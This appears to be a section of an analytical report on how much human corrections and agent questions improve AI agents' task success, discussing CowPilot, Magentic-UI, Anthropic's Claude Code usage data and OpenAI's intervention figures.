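Software agents are easier to compare with and without help, because researchers can give them the same task again. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 27 web tasks with two AI models, GPT-4o and a much smaller Llama model. The agent highlighted its next step and went ahead if the user did nothing for five seconds. The user could reject the step, take over for a while, and hand control back. This is management by exception, with help that the agent doesn't request.

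*Magentic-UI* tested a mixture of requested and unrequested help on the 162 GAIA questions, using two AI models as simulated users. One had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. The other had no extra information but was a stronger model than the one the agents ran on.

| Agent and user | Agent alone | With the user | Value added | The user's part |
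|---|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot with GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 47 points | 15% of steps |
| CowPilot with Llama | 4% | 81% | 77 points | 47% of steps |
| *Magentic-UI*, user with extra information | 30.3% | 51.9% | 21.6 points | Agents asked for help in 10% of tasks |
| *Magentic-UI*, user on a stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% | 12.3 points | Agents asked for help in 4.3% of tasks |

#### Small corrections with a large effect

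With GPT-4o, CowPilot's users intervened less than once per task on average, often when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening a list of customers instead of a list of orders. One click on a web page can be enough for a stuck agent to finish by itself, much as a waypoint can help a robot get past an obstacle.

The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system well and could overrule the agent's judgement of whether a task had succeeded. Other people would probably notice fewer errors. The step count also excludes the time users spent watching. The GPT-4o agent took 6.4 steps per task, and if it paused for the full five seconds at each step, the user spent about half a minute watching it.

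People working with GPT-4o completed six percentage points more of the tasks than people working without an agent, who completed 89%. Over 27 tasks, that difference is fewer than two tasks per person and could easily be chance. The stronger result is that people working with the agent had about the same success while taking 1.1 steps of their own per task, compared with 9.9 for people working alone.

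#### How much came from the agent's questions

The *Magentic-UI* agents' requests for help can't account for most of the gain. The agents asked the user that ran on the stronger model for help in only 4.3% of tasks. Even if all of those tasks went from failure to success, they would explain only 4.3 of the 12.3 points gained. With the better-informed user, requests can explain at most 10 of the 21.6 points.

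The rest of the improvement must have come from other sources or from chance variation between runs. The simulated users also commented on the agents' plan at the start and supplied a final answer if the agents gave none. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Its notes often contained the correct answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the user looking it up. The researchers tried to prevent the user from revealing answers to the agents, but estimate that it still did so in 6% of the tasks the agents answered themselves.

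They describe the experiment as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time, not only when the system consults them. That assumes the extra interventions help. Real people can also give bad advice, lose interest, or miss errors that an attentive AI model would catch, so the true value could be below that bound.

A designer could instead run the agents on the stronger model. *Magentic-UI* reports that agents running on it scored 42.5% alone on another set of GAIA questions, almost the same as the weaker agents with the stronger model as their user. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the similar scores suggest that the extra information helps more than advice from a somewhat better reasoner.

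#### Whether corrections ever lowered success

Corrections improved the average result for every agent in the table, but they may still have spoiled some tasks. A gain of 47 points could mean that corrections repaired 47 tasks per 100 and spoiled none, or that they repaired 52 and spoiled five. Replays could show which happened.

The Llama results come closest to a loss, but only when the team is compared with people working alone. The team completed 81% of the tasks, and people alone completed 89%, although the users greatly improved the agent's performance. They may have completed fewer tasks with the agent because they had to clean up after its mistakes or because they let it continue for too long. They did save more than half of their own steps, so the agent could still be worth using when missing a task does little harm.

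A correction can also fail because the agent ignores it. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* user study changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed results. One complained that the system seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do and didn't adapt to an option they added. Ignored corrections lower c in the break-even rule, so the same user effort adds less.

### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

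In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of everyday use of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff. The Decoder reports that the agent also asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. This fits the rule for asking if harder tasks carry a greater risk of error. The frequencies don't show whether the agent asked about the right things, or how many mistakes it made without asking.

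The reasons for stopping are more informative. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a company blog post about the same analysis, gives these shares:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent | To gather diagnostic information | 21% |
| The agent | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| The user | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
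| The user | Because the agent seemed stuck or slow | 17% |
| The user | Because they had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Some users interrupted the agent to supply context it lacked, while others interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. A count of interruptions includes both, even though the second group wasn't correcting anything. Many of the agent's own questions were about what the user wanted. A wrong guess about that can ruin a task even if the code works, and more computing won't reliably reveal what the user prefers.

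*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that success on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less correction, or users may have learned to give it clearer instructions and leave it alone. The figures don't show how the agent would have done without the remaining interventions.

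#### Needing help and gaining from it

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome.

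OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed. That is plausible, but a task that involved an intervention didn't necessarily need one. Suppose one agent would complete 60 of 100 tasks alone. Its user makes minor changes in 40 of those 60, and the agent completes the same 60. Two-thirds of its successes involved interventions, but the user didn't raise its success rate. Another agent would complete 40 of 100 tasks alone, and its user helps it complete 20 more without intervening in the rest. Only a third of its successes involved interventions, but the user raised its success rate by 20 percentage points.

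The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that an intervention spoiled. Comparing success rates with and without interventions wouldn't show whether interventions help either, because users are more likely to step in when a task is hard. OpenAI could learn more by replaying a sample of tasks without the intervention, as Canale and Soulis did, though this would be harder with research tasks that last hours and depend on experiments still running elsewhere.
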